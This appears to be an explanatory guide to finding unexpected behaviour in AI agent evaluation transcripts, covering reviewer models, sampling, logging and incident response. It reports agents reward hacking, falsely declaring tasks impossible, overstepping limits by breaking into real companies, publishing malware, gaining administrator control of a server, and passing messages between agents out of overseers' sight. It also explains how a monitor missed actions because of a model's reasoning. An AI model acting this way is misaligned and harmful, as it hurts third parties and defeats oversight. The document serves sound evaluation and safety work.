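Most teams no longer need to build such a system from scratch. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets a user describe a behaviour in ordinary language and has a model search for it across thousands of transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports one trial of this kind of search. The project ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000, and used Docent on 2,184 of the transcripts.

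Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the test's answers online, on a research site or on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets. Agents handling airline bookings had charged the wrong credit card. The search also uncovered an artefact in the official scaffold for the airline test, which gave each model worked examples taken from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on the runs that used this scaffold and had to exclude them all.

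UK AISI worked with the company Meridian Labs to build another tool, *Inspect Scout*, which searches transcripts with reviewer models or simple text patterns and compares the results with human labels. An earlier UK AISI case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), analysed 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own safety tests. Several agents gave up easily, and in about 30% of their messages they in effect claimed that the task could not be solved with the information provided. UK AISI had also told the agents to use a tool on every turn, but two did so less than half the time. A team that saw only the pass rates might have mistaken both problems for a lack of ability.

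Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, generates new transcripts as well as analysing them. One model holds simulated conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour.

There are few published measurements of how accurate reviewer models are, and most cover behaviour that is easy to define.

| Behaviour the reviewer looked for | Result | Size of the check |
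|---|---|---|
| Breaking an instruction, web tasks (Kapoor and colleagues) | 87% of flags correct | 49 flags |
| Checking its own work, research tasks (Kapoor and colleagues) | 100% of flags correct | 31 flags |
| Breaking an instruction, airline tasks (Kapoor and colleagues) | 94% of flags correct | 36 flags |
| Refusing the task, hacking challenges (Dubois and colleagues) | F1 score of 0.998 | 400 samples |
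| Cheating, research tasks (METR) | Caught 2 of the 3 cases that high scores had revealed | 3 runs |

For the first three results, Kapoor and colleagues measured precision but not recall, because measuring recall would have meant searching long transcripts for cases the reviewer had missed. The samples are also small, so even if all 31 flags in a sample are correct, as many as one in ten of the remaining flags could still be wrong. For one of the behaviours, they compared the reviewer with a second model and found good agreement, but two models can agree and both be wrong.

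The F1 score combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect, so 0.998 is excellent. But the researcher who built the reviewer also labelled the samples, and refusals are easy to detect. Even so, a first attempt that searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals phrased in other ways. Checking the improved version also showed that some agents avoided the work by declaring it impossible, which the definition of a refusal had not clearly covered.

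Nobody has measured how well reviewer models detect behaviour that their instructions don't describe, which is what matters most for side findings.

### Estimating how many cases a search missed

Searching the same runs with two methods gives a rough idea of what both missed. METR compared its two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an older model than o3. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking. The reviewer model found two more, and the inspection of high scores found one more, so METR knew of five cases in all.

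Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, using a method called capture-recapture. METR did not make such an estimate, but its counts are enough for one. The high scores revealed three cases, and the reviewer caught two of them. If the reviewer also caught two thirds of all the cases in the set, its total of four implies about six cases (4 × 3 ÷ 2). Both searches would then have missed one case.

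The estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, so that a case found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. That is doubtful here, because a blatant cheat probably earns a high score and is also easy for a reviewer to recognise. If so, the reviewer catches a smaller share of the other cases, and the true total is higher than six. Five cases are also far too few for a reliable estimate. Finding two cases out of three is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, so the total could be anything from the five known cases to about 40. The data support no more than METR's own conclusion that its counts might be a significant underestimate.

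Reading a sample of the unflagged runs is a more direct check, but the sample has to be large. In the earlier example with 10,000 runs, 14 cases of cheating remain among about 9,450 unflagged runs. Someone who read 100 of these would have about a one in seven chance of finding any.

METR tried a small version of this check with OpenAI's help. OpenAI ran a METR classifier on o3's private reasoning in 2,752 past queries and shared the 15 most suspicious examples, along with 10 picked at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged examples contained reasoning about reward hacking. Ten unflagged examples are too few to show how often the classifier missed such reasoning.

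Rare cases take less work to find if they make up a larger share of what the team reads. For example, a team looking for agents that copy answers from the web can first select every run that used the internet and read only those. It can also plant a few artificial examples of cheating to see whether the reviewer flags them, much as a laboratory runs a known standard as a control.

### Adding a control condition

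A behaviour may look odd only because the reader does not know what is normal. For comparison, the team can run a control condition, changing one thing about the task or giving the same task to someone else.

METR used variations of the prompt to check whether o3 had simply misunderstood what it was supposed to do. On one task o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of 20 runs. METR then added one of four instructions to the prompt and repeated the 20 runs for each, with these results as Rogero reproduces them:

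| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be chance. But o3 cheated in most runs whatever it was told, so unclear instructions are not a good explanation for its cheating on this task.

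People can serve as a control too. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and rewards good scores, yet it knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. It adds that people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Comparing models can reveal a side finding that their scores would not suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the airline test. Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules, and found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in.

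Controls add to the cost of an evaluation, and they cannot reveal a behaviour that is equally common in every condition. The team also has to choose what to vary, and it will tend to choose factors it already suspects matter.

### Keeping system and network records

A transcript usually contains what the model wrote and what its tools returned. If a command starts a program that keeps running on its own, the transcript may not show what the program did. Separate records of file changes, network requests and running processes can show this without relying on the model's description of its actions. For instance, a firewall alert first drew attention to unexpected activity by an agent called ROME.

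If no one keeps or reads such records, a team may learn of a problem only when something breaks. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI did not know until the activity caused a crash in early July 2026.

The records should also cover everything the model received, including error messages and example files. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, the error messages showed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". The models could tell from this that they were in a test, and researchers discovered the clue only later.

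Most network activity is harmless. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mainly to install software. A list of permitted addresses makes the exceptions easier to spot, since any attempt to reach another address is worth checking. But these records show only what happened, so the team still needs the transcript to work out what the model was trying to do. They also don't help with side findings that consist of words, like the remark about the pizza.

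### Asking questions outside the test's purpose

A person who reads a transcript to find out why the agent failed will mostly notice reasons for failure. A few broad questions can help them notice other things, such as whether the agent did anything the task didn't require, tried to access anything it hadn't been given, or commented on the test or the people running it. Each answer can be one line, and "nothing" is usually enough.

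Reviewer models can also answer such questions. CAISI's system includes an "other" category for kinds of cheating not on its list, and Dubois and colleagues recommend such a category for finding new patterns. They also advise asking the reviewer model to quote the relevant passage, because reviewer models sometimes report things that are not in the transcript.

Teams can use broad questions such as "did the agent cheat?" to find unexpected behaviours, because they cannot precisely define a behaviour they have not seen yet. Once they find one, they can define it before measuring how often it occurs. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to move away from open-ended questions and towards precise definitions that people have checked. That is right for counting a behaviour, since nobody can interpret a count based on a vague question.

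OpenAI has tried a broad search of real conversations using Sheahan's method, published in early 2026. Reasoning models look for conversations in which the user becomes more frustrated or upset, then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. They group similar problems so that patterns are easier to see. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the code deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the fault became apparent only when the user complained.

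Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as randomly chosen ones to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. This is a modest improvement: if 1% of all conversations contained a violation, a reader would still go through about 50 of the selected ones to find one. AI reviewers do most of that reading. On a test set with expert labels, the newer GPT-5 found more of the real problems than o3 or o1, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'.

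The method found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but it is still likely to miss harm that leaves the user content, such as flattery or a wrong answer that the user believes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by Transluce's Docent team, instead searched 8,600 transcripts of real programming sessions directly for particular kinds of misconduct, including false claims of success and attempts to weaken checks on the agent's work. A direct search does not depend on the user's reaction, but it finds only what its designers thought to describe.

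### Dividing the reading time

This reading takes time and money that could go toward more runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a small set of transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. They do not measure this, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard offers some support. Its team might have saved most of the $1,000 by reading a few transcripts and the example file before starting the full airline evaluation.

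A team should begin with a small trial, perhaps ten runs, and read all of them. After the full evaluation, a reader can get through about 48 transcripts in a working day, at ten minutes each. A reasonable split would be 20 chosen at random, 12 with unusual scores and 16 that a reviewer model has flagged. If one flag in ten is correct, those 16 will probably include one or two real cases. The random 20 will probably contain no rare misconduct, but they show the reader what an ordinary run looks like, which makes an odd one easier to recognise.

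## Recording a surprise when it happens

A reader who finds something odd in a transcript will probably remember the behaviour longer than the details, such as the model version, the prompt, and how many ordinary runs they had read first. A log of surprises is a dated list where the team records all of this the same day, before anyone has decided whether the finding matters.

Laboratory scientists already keep records like this. The US National Institutes of Health's *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2025) says the agency's scientists should record who did the work, what they did, when, why and how, what materials they used, what they found, how they interpret it, and what they will do next. Another person should be able to reconstruct the work from the record. In an AI evaluation, the materials are the exact model version, prompt, scaffold and settings, since changing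 any of them can change what the model does.

### An invented entry

The case below is invented, including all names and numbers. An agent in a coding test has deleted a log file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 2026-031, opened 12 May 2026, 15:40 UTC |
| Expected | The agent repairs a date parser. Nobody had made a prediction about other files. |
| Seen | After three failed test runs, the agent deleted `build.log`, which listed those failures. It then repaired the parser and passed. Its final message does not mention the deletion. |
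| Run and transcript | Task 17, attempt 4 of 5, run 8c21, messages 41–44. The run ended on 11 May at 02:13 UTC. |
| Model | Full version name "example-model-2026-04-02", reached through the developer's servers |
| Prompt | System prompt version 6 and task text version 3 (copies attached). Neither mentions log files. |
| Scaffold and settings | Code version 4f9e, temperature 1.0, limit of 100 steps, no internet |
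| Seen by | R. Osei, reading transcripts on 12 May at 15:10 UTC |
| Runs examined | 23 of 500, read in full from a random list of 40. The other 22 contained no deletions. No automated search yet. |
| When the guesses arose | After reading this run |
| First guesses | (a) The agent was clearing old output before a fresh test, which programmers often do. (b) A script in the task deletes the file. (c) The agent was hiding its failures. Nothing yet favours (c). |
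| Saved | Workspace, full transcript and raw model calls. The system had already wiped the workspaces of attempts 1 to 3. |
| Next check | Search all 500 runs for deleted files and read every match. L. Marin, by 14 May. |

Osei wrote in the entry that the agent "deleted" the file, and kept "hiding" for the guesses. If she had written that the agent covered its tracks, later readers would have started from her interpretation. She included the dull explanations because they are often right and somebody has to rule them out.

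The next check is assigned to a named person with a due date because questions that no one in particular is responsible for tend to go unanswered. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) similarly recommends tracking each security incident's status, the expected time frame for each assigned action, and the next steps.

If Marin discovers that a script deleted the file, she should add a dated line saying so and leave the original guesses unchanged. UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, handles score edits in a similar way. According to its *Log Files*, when someone edits a score with the built-in function, the software keeps the old value and can store the editor's name and reason.

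### The number of runs read and the time of the idea

With some effort, a team could recover most of this entry from its stored files a month later, but not how many runs Osei had read or when she first suspected the agent of hiding something.

Evaluation software can store every run, but the stored runs don't show which ones a person opened, whether she read them to the end, or how she chose them. One deletion in 23 runs suggests a rate of about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 22%. Somebody who later divided by all 500 runs would get 0.2%, about twenty times lower, although nobody had looked at the other 477. Osei probably couldn't say how many runs she had read, because people rarely count the transcripts in which nothing struck them. An automated search can leave a better record, but the team still has to note which transcripts it covered, since a search can miss some,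 as Anthropic's first scan of its past runs did.

The time matters because the run that prompted the suspicion cannot also test it. Now that Osei has the suspicion, she may also notice deletions in the remaining 17 transcripts that she would have passed over in the first 22. A line written at the time separates the two groups. File dates show when a run ended, not when somebody thought of an explanation for it. A chat message sometimes shows that, but a team shouldn't rely on having one.

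### The scruff on Jocelyn Bell's charts

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell was a doctoral student at Cambridge, searching for quasars (distant, compact sources of radio waves) with a new radio telescope. *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (Bell Burnell, 1979) describes how the telescope scanned the sky once every four days and its pens drew 96 feet of chart a day. She analysed the charts by hand. The group had decided not to use a computer at first, partly because a person can recognise different kinds of signal and it is hard to program a computer to do so.

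Jocelyn Bell Burnell soon learned to recognise quasars and interference from nearby equipment on her radio telescope's chart. Occasionally there was a bit of "scruff" that did not look exactly like either. According to her lecture slides, on the Auckland University of Technology website, the scruff took up about a quarter of an inch in 400 feet of chart, or one part in 19,000.

Then she realised she had seen the scruff before, in records of the same patch of sky. A single odd trace could have been almost anything, but she could compare this one with earlier charts. Its position also helped to identify the source. The scruff came four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, so it was unlikely to come from anything on Earth, according to notes from the University of British Columbia. It turned out to be the first known pulsar, a star that appears to pulse at very regular intervals.

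The routine charts were useful again when she tried to record the signal at higher speed. For weeks the fast recordings showed only noise, and the source seemed to have gone. Then one day she skipped the fast recording to attend a lecture, and the routine chart showed that the scruff had been there. After finding a second source, she searched several miles of old chart for scruff she had missed, and found some faint candidates but nothing as definite as the first four sources. Without the old charts, she could not have said how rare such signals were in her survey.

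Evaluators can sort a log by task and step if each entry records both. Sorting might show that three seemingly unrelated deletions, each in a different week, all happened on task 17, which would make the task itself a possible cause.

The date of this discovery is uncertain. NRAO's *Tick Tock, Pulsating Star* says that Bell noticed the scruff on 6 August 1967. She remembered noticing it six or eight weeks after the survey started, and the telescope began operating in July, so the earliest date that fits is around the middle of August. 6 August may be the date of the chart rather than the day she noticed the scruff. She also warned that it was difficult to remember everything accurately after eight or nine years. The invented entry therefore gives separate dates for the run and the reading.

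### The ozone readings that NASA kept

In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978 but was not the first to report the loss. Teaching material such as Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives the popular explanation that NASA's scientists had programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low values only when they went back to the full record.

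Two of the NASA scientists give a different account. In a letter printed in Pukelsheim (1990), *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Richard McPeters says that the software never simply threw data out. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and the software flagged as doubtful any ozone value below 180 Dobson units (a measure of how much ozone lies overhead). Nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add a technical reason for the flag. The calculation relied on standard ozone profiles from 200 to 650 units and was unreliable far outside that range.

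When the team processed the data for October 1983 in the middle of 1984, the number of flags jumped. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team found the problem within hours. The team then compared the satellite readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 units. The station was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but the NASA team could not have known that. In October 1984, new readings from the station agreed with the satellite. In December, the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference due the following August, but the British paper came out before the conference took place.

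Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in defending their team, but the conference summary survives, and both NASA accounts date it to late 1984. So the popular story is very probably wrong, both about the software and about when NASA noticed. Farman was more critical of NASA. In an oral history quoted by a reader of Gavin's blog post on the episode, he said that NASA had been flagging something like 70% of the October data and that nobody was told. He was not at NASA and may have been mistaken about that, but the remedy he proposed is still a good one, a short monthly message saying how much data the software has set aside. He also granted that NASA had not deleted the readings and could go back to them.

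Accounts disagree about when the team processed the October data. McPeters's letter gives July 1984, his later article with Bhartia gives June, and *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) gives August. The difference does not matter for ozone, but it shows that people can later misdate even an important surprise.

Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, noticed the decline because he had made a definite prediction. In UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, he says he expected one year's values to match those from a decade earlier, and they did not. In October 1983 he wrote to a NASA centre at Wallops Island, reported values of around 200 units, and asked whether satellite data could confirm them. Wallops replied that it had passed the letter to a colleague. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that this colleague contacted the satellite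 team, which worked at a different centre. Nobody could have answered Shanklin in 1983, because the satellite data were not ready. But if someone had kept his question open, in mid-1984 the team would have had readings from a second ground station to compare with the South Pole's.

### What to save first

A filter that labels readings does little harm as long as somebody looks at the labels, but a filter that deletes the readings removes the evidence. Many ordinary steps in an evaluation also remove evidence. For example, the system may wipe the agent's workspace after each run or reuse it for the next one, and the scaffold may shorten long tool outputs before saving them.

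Computer security has a standard answer. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, tell administrators to collect first and analyse later, to start with whatever will vanish soonest, and not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting. Adapted to an evaluation, the order is roughly this:

1. Running programs and memory. Pause the environment if possible, because shutting it down erases both.
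2. The agent's files, including temporary ones.
3. The full transcript, with the raw requests to the model and its raw replies. By default, Inspect saves these only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, so the team has to switch on full logging before the evaluation starts.
4. Network and system records, which many organisations delete after a fixed period.
5. The prompt, scaffold, scorer code and settings. Inspect can write a run's configuration to a file that starts the same evaluation again.

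If the run may be harming someone outside the test, stopping the harm comes before any of this.

An outside evaluator cannot save a copy of the model. The developer can withdraw it, or change the model behind a name so that the same configuration file runs a different test. The best the team can do is record the full version name and repeat the task a few times while that version is still available.

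Brezinski and Killalea advise working on a copy of the evidence, recording how far each machine's clock is from standard time, and noting who was present and what they observed. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, will later show whether anyone has altered the file.

Logging software can miss things too. Inspect's list of bug fixes includes one for agent commands that could bypass transcript recording and one for a function that missed some runs when reading a log. Inspect also warns that runs saved to the same shared storage can overwrite earlier logs unless each run has its own folder. A team that finds nothing odd in a log should therefore check that the log contains every run.

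### How much to log

Saving every transcript automatically is usually worth the storage space. NIH requires its scientists to keep all primary data, including data that never led to a publication, for at least seven years after a project ends. For very large sets of images, it lets laboratories keep some as recorded and compress the rest. Transcripts compress well, and Inspect's developers report that a recent change shrank the logs of typical agent tests about tenfold. Privacy can be a better reason than storage for keeping less, because transcripts may contain passwords or personal information. NIST recommends restricting access to incident records for similar reasons.

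Written entries take up a person's time. Suppose a reader gets through 48 transcripts a day and finds something odd in half of them, much as Dunbar's immunologists were surprised by about half of their results. Writing 24 full entries at 20 minutes each would take eight hours, the whole working day, while writing one line for each at a minute apiece would take 24 minutes.

A team can write one line for every oddity, giving the run, what happened and how many runs the reader has gone through so far. A full entry is worth writing when the behaviour might affect people outside the test, might have changed a score, contradicts an assumption behind the test, or happens a second time. Kellner's technicians probably wouldn't have written a full entry about the rabbits' ears, but a single line would have left a record for someone to find.

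Any such threshold reflects what the team already thinks is important, just as the 180-unit limit reflected what ozone scientists had seen before. A jump in the number of flags was NASA's first sign of the ozone hole, so someone should count the one-line notes every week and look for a similar jump.

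## Findings that call for action the same day

Most logged surprises can wait a week, but a few need action the same day because the agent has affected people who have nothing to do with the test. Before a team asks whether a side finding is interesting, or even real, it should ask whether the run may be harming anyone outside the test now.

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to ask whether findings about their own models called for action the same day. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking skill. Anthropic then found that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a similar admission from Meta.

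### Deciding what is urgent

A reader can often tell from the transcript within minutes whether a finding needs action the same day. The reader checks whether the run reached a computer, an account or a person outside the evaluator's control, and whether other runs are using the same setup at that moment. A transcript from three months ago can be as urgent as one from this morning, because software that an agent has published stays available until somebody removes it, and a stolen password works until its owner changes it. The remark about pizza and the invented deletion of `build.log` are not urgent, since both stayed inside the test.

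The team will seldom be sure that an alarm is real, and it should not wait for certainty before stopping the evaluation. Suppose that stopping wastes one day of work, and that letting a real intrusion continue does as much damage as losing 100 days. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. The figure of 100 is invented, and nobody can measure such damage exactly. But the evaluator loses the day of work while the intrusion harms somebody else, so a team that counts only its own losses will stop too rarely.

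Tests of hacking skill often set off security alarms, and a team that stops for each one may never finish, so the team should choose carefully which alarms stop a test. A team can stop every time the model contacts an address that is not on the permitted list and still finish, because the task doesn't require such contact, as it does scanning a practice network.

### The order of action

1. Stop the runs. This means every run that shares the suspect setup, not just the one somebody happened to read. A pause is enough if it also stops the harm.
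2. Preserve the records, in the order given earlier, and switch off any automatic deletion.
3. Tell those affected. They need times, accounts and addresses so that they can change passwords and search their own records. The law may also set a deadline.
4. Search for further instances, in old runs as well as current ones.
5. Explain why it happened.

Different people can do several of these steps at once, so the order matters most when there are too few people to do that. Explanation comes last because it takes longest and the other steps can go ahead without it. For example, a company can change a stolen password without knowing whether the model thought it was in a simulation.

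Transcripts can be spoofed, which is another reason to keep system and network records to check them against. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in its investigation of the intrusion were spoofed.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a run without calling a meeting. After its own incident, OpenAI said it would settle in advance who decides whether to pause tests, isolate systems and notify outsiders. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when paged staff do not respond.

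### Anthropic's review in July

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the July dates, and a later Anthropic assessment gives the rest.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
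|---|---|
| Thursday 23 July | Began the review, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations |
| Friday 24 July | Identified three incidents |
| Monday 27 July | Notified the firm that built the tests and contacted the affected organisations |
| Thursday 30 July | Published its account |
| August | Found transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident |
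| 9 September | Published a revised explanation |
| 10 September | Corrected two details in it |

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

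In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and took credentials and customer data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped after identifying the company as real.

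These six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading a random sample of 100 would have had less than a 0.5% chance of seeing any of them. The earliest dated from April, so at least twelve weeks passed before anyone at Anthropic knew.

Anthropic was right to stop its tests when transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet, before it had confirmed an intrusion. It was slower to tell the affected organisations. It contacted them three days after identifying the incidents, and two of those days were a weekend. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A team may need time to work out whom to call, but during those days the companies did not know to change their stolen credentials.

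The same applies to Irregular, which Anthropic also notified on the Monday. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions the outlet's earlier reporting of three breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor. If a vendor's other customers are running similar exercises, they need the warning as soon as the first customer has it.

### The transcripts that the first search missed

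Reading 141,006 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 23,500 hours, so Anthropic used an agentic search, in which a model looks through the transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, then tried seven more times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going.

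In July, Anthropic said that the earliest incidents dated from April. This was wrong by about three months because the search had missed some relevant transcripts, and better judgement by the reviewer would not have fixed that. A team can guard against such gaps by comparing the list of runs searched with a list of all runs from the system that launched them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (helper models that an agent starts). An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 700 years of full-time work to read them, so Claude reviewed them instead. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as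 severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts and one in 69 million overall. These fractions show how hard the runs were to find, but they are little guide to how readily Claude attacks real systems, because most of the 481 million transcripts gave it no occasion to. A useful rate would be calculated only from runs in which the model was stuck on a hacking task and had an open connection.

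Checking that the scan found the four known incidents again was sensible, much like planting artificial cases for a reviewer to catch. But finding all four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 40%, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the scan. The initial scan would also have missed any harmful run that left no sign of internet access.

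A reviewer model can also miss incidents because of what it is given to read. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor needed the reasoning to catch the internal research model's run, which it flagged only when the model remarked on the harm it had done. A search for further instances should therefore review each transcript twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without.

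Besides Anthropic's four incidents, UK AISI reported one from its own testing of Mythos 5, and Anthropic left that one for a later assessment. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told the maintainer of a real software project that their warning was unfair. METR (2026) also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and said at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

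### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that Claude had been misinformed about the internet and had arguably acted reasonably in treating what it found as part of the exercise. The main evidence was what the models had written in their reasoning.

Six weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

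Anthropic showed each tool output from the original Mythos 5 run separately to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but mostly didn't while working on the task.

Anthropic also used resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a saved transcript, sometimes after editing the earlier text, and count how often it repeats the behavior.

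| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% instead of about 11%, but acted outside the test about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do so |
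| Internal research model | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | An inserted thought that the situation was real | It stopped in all of them |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a real business | It used the company's site in 67%, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It used the site in 23%, mostly just to read |

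Evidence that made Mythos 5 doubt that the internet was simulated did not make it act less, unless it was told outright that the internet was real. This suggests that it did not act only because it thought the internet was simulated. Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than whether the company was real. The July account had already noted that Opus 4.7 recognised the company as real and kept going.

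The 5.5% figure undermines a hopeful observation Anthropic made in July. Its newest model was the one that stopped, which Anthropic called consistent with more advanced models behaving better, while warning that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The replays suggest that the stop was largely luck. Without that luck, the model might still have stopped later. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

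The replays also seem to weaken Anthropic's July suggestion that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start would have been much further back for most of it. Such an instruction might still work better than a reminder in the middle of an attack, because the model would not yet have committed to a plan, but a team shouldn't count on it.

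The misconfigured network still matters, and Anthropic believes none of this would have happened without it. The Next Web attributes the four incidents to a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four separate failures by models, because all four occurred in one supplier's exercises. But a shared supplier cannot explain why models behave so differently under similar conditions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and ran eight models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and between 21% and 39% for the other six.

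These rates depend on the setup. The model playing the environment was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and some models correctly supposed they were in a simulation. The replays are also limited because they start partway through a run in which the model may already be misbehaving, and because Anthropic relied heavily on other models to classify the results. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

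The new explanation changes what needs fixing. Closing the connection is enough if the network was the only problem, but if the model is also at fault, it may act the same way wherever another barrier fails. Anthropic now includes scenarios based on these incidents in its pre-release testing. It also concluded that it had made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by leaving out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible.

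Independent confirmation would help, because Anthropic was studying its own models. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but its later publications on Anthropic are about other matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August, before the revised explanation appeared. METR's report of 5 November is about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The revised explanation is better supported than the July one, but that support comes from Anthropic.

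### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic but acted later. In May 2026 its agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal software server, which they were not supposed to use that way. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity, along with internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI's technical report shows that some of its staff knew of the activity more than five weeks before a crash in early July. According to Rogero, OpenAI learned of it only from that crash.

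On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

A server crash on 4 July gave responders another chance to investigate. They found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and closed the routes they knew about. But they restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July before finding out what else the agents had been doing, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant, although another team had seen some of them in May.

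The responders' June decision was harder to get right than it now looks, because they had an alarm from a hacking test, inside OpenAI's own network, with no sign of an outside victim. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* nevertheless describes the timeline as the interesting part of the report, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. By the rule above, a 1% chance that the agents would reach an outsider would have justified losing a day. The team that had seen internet access in May had grounds for a much higher estimate.

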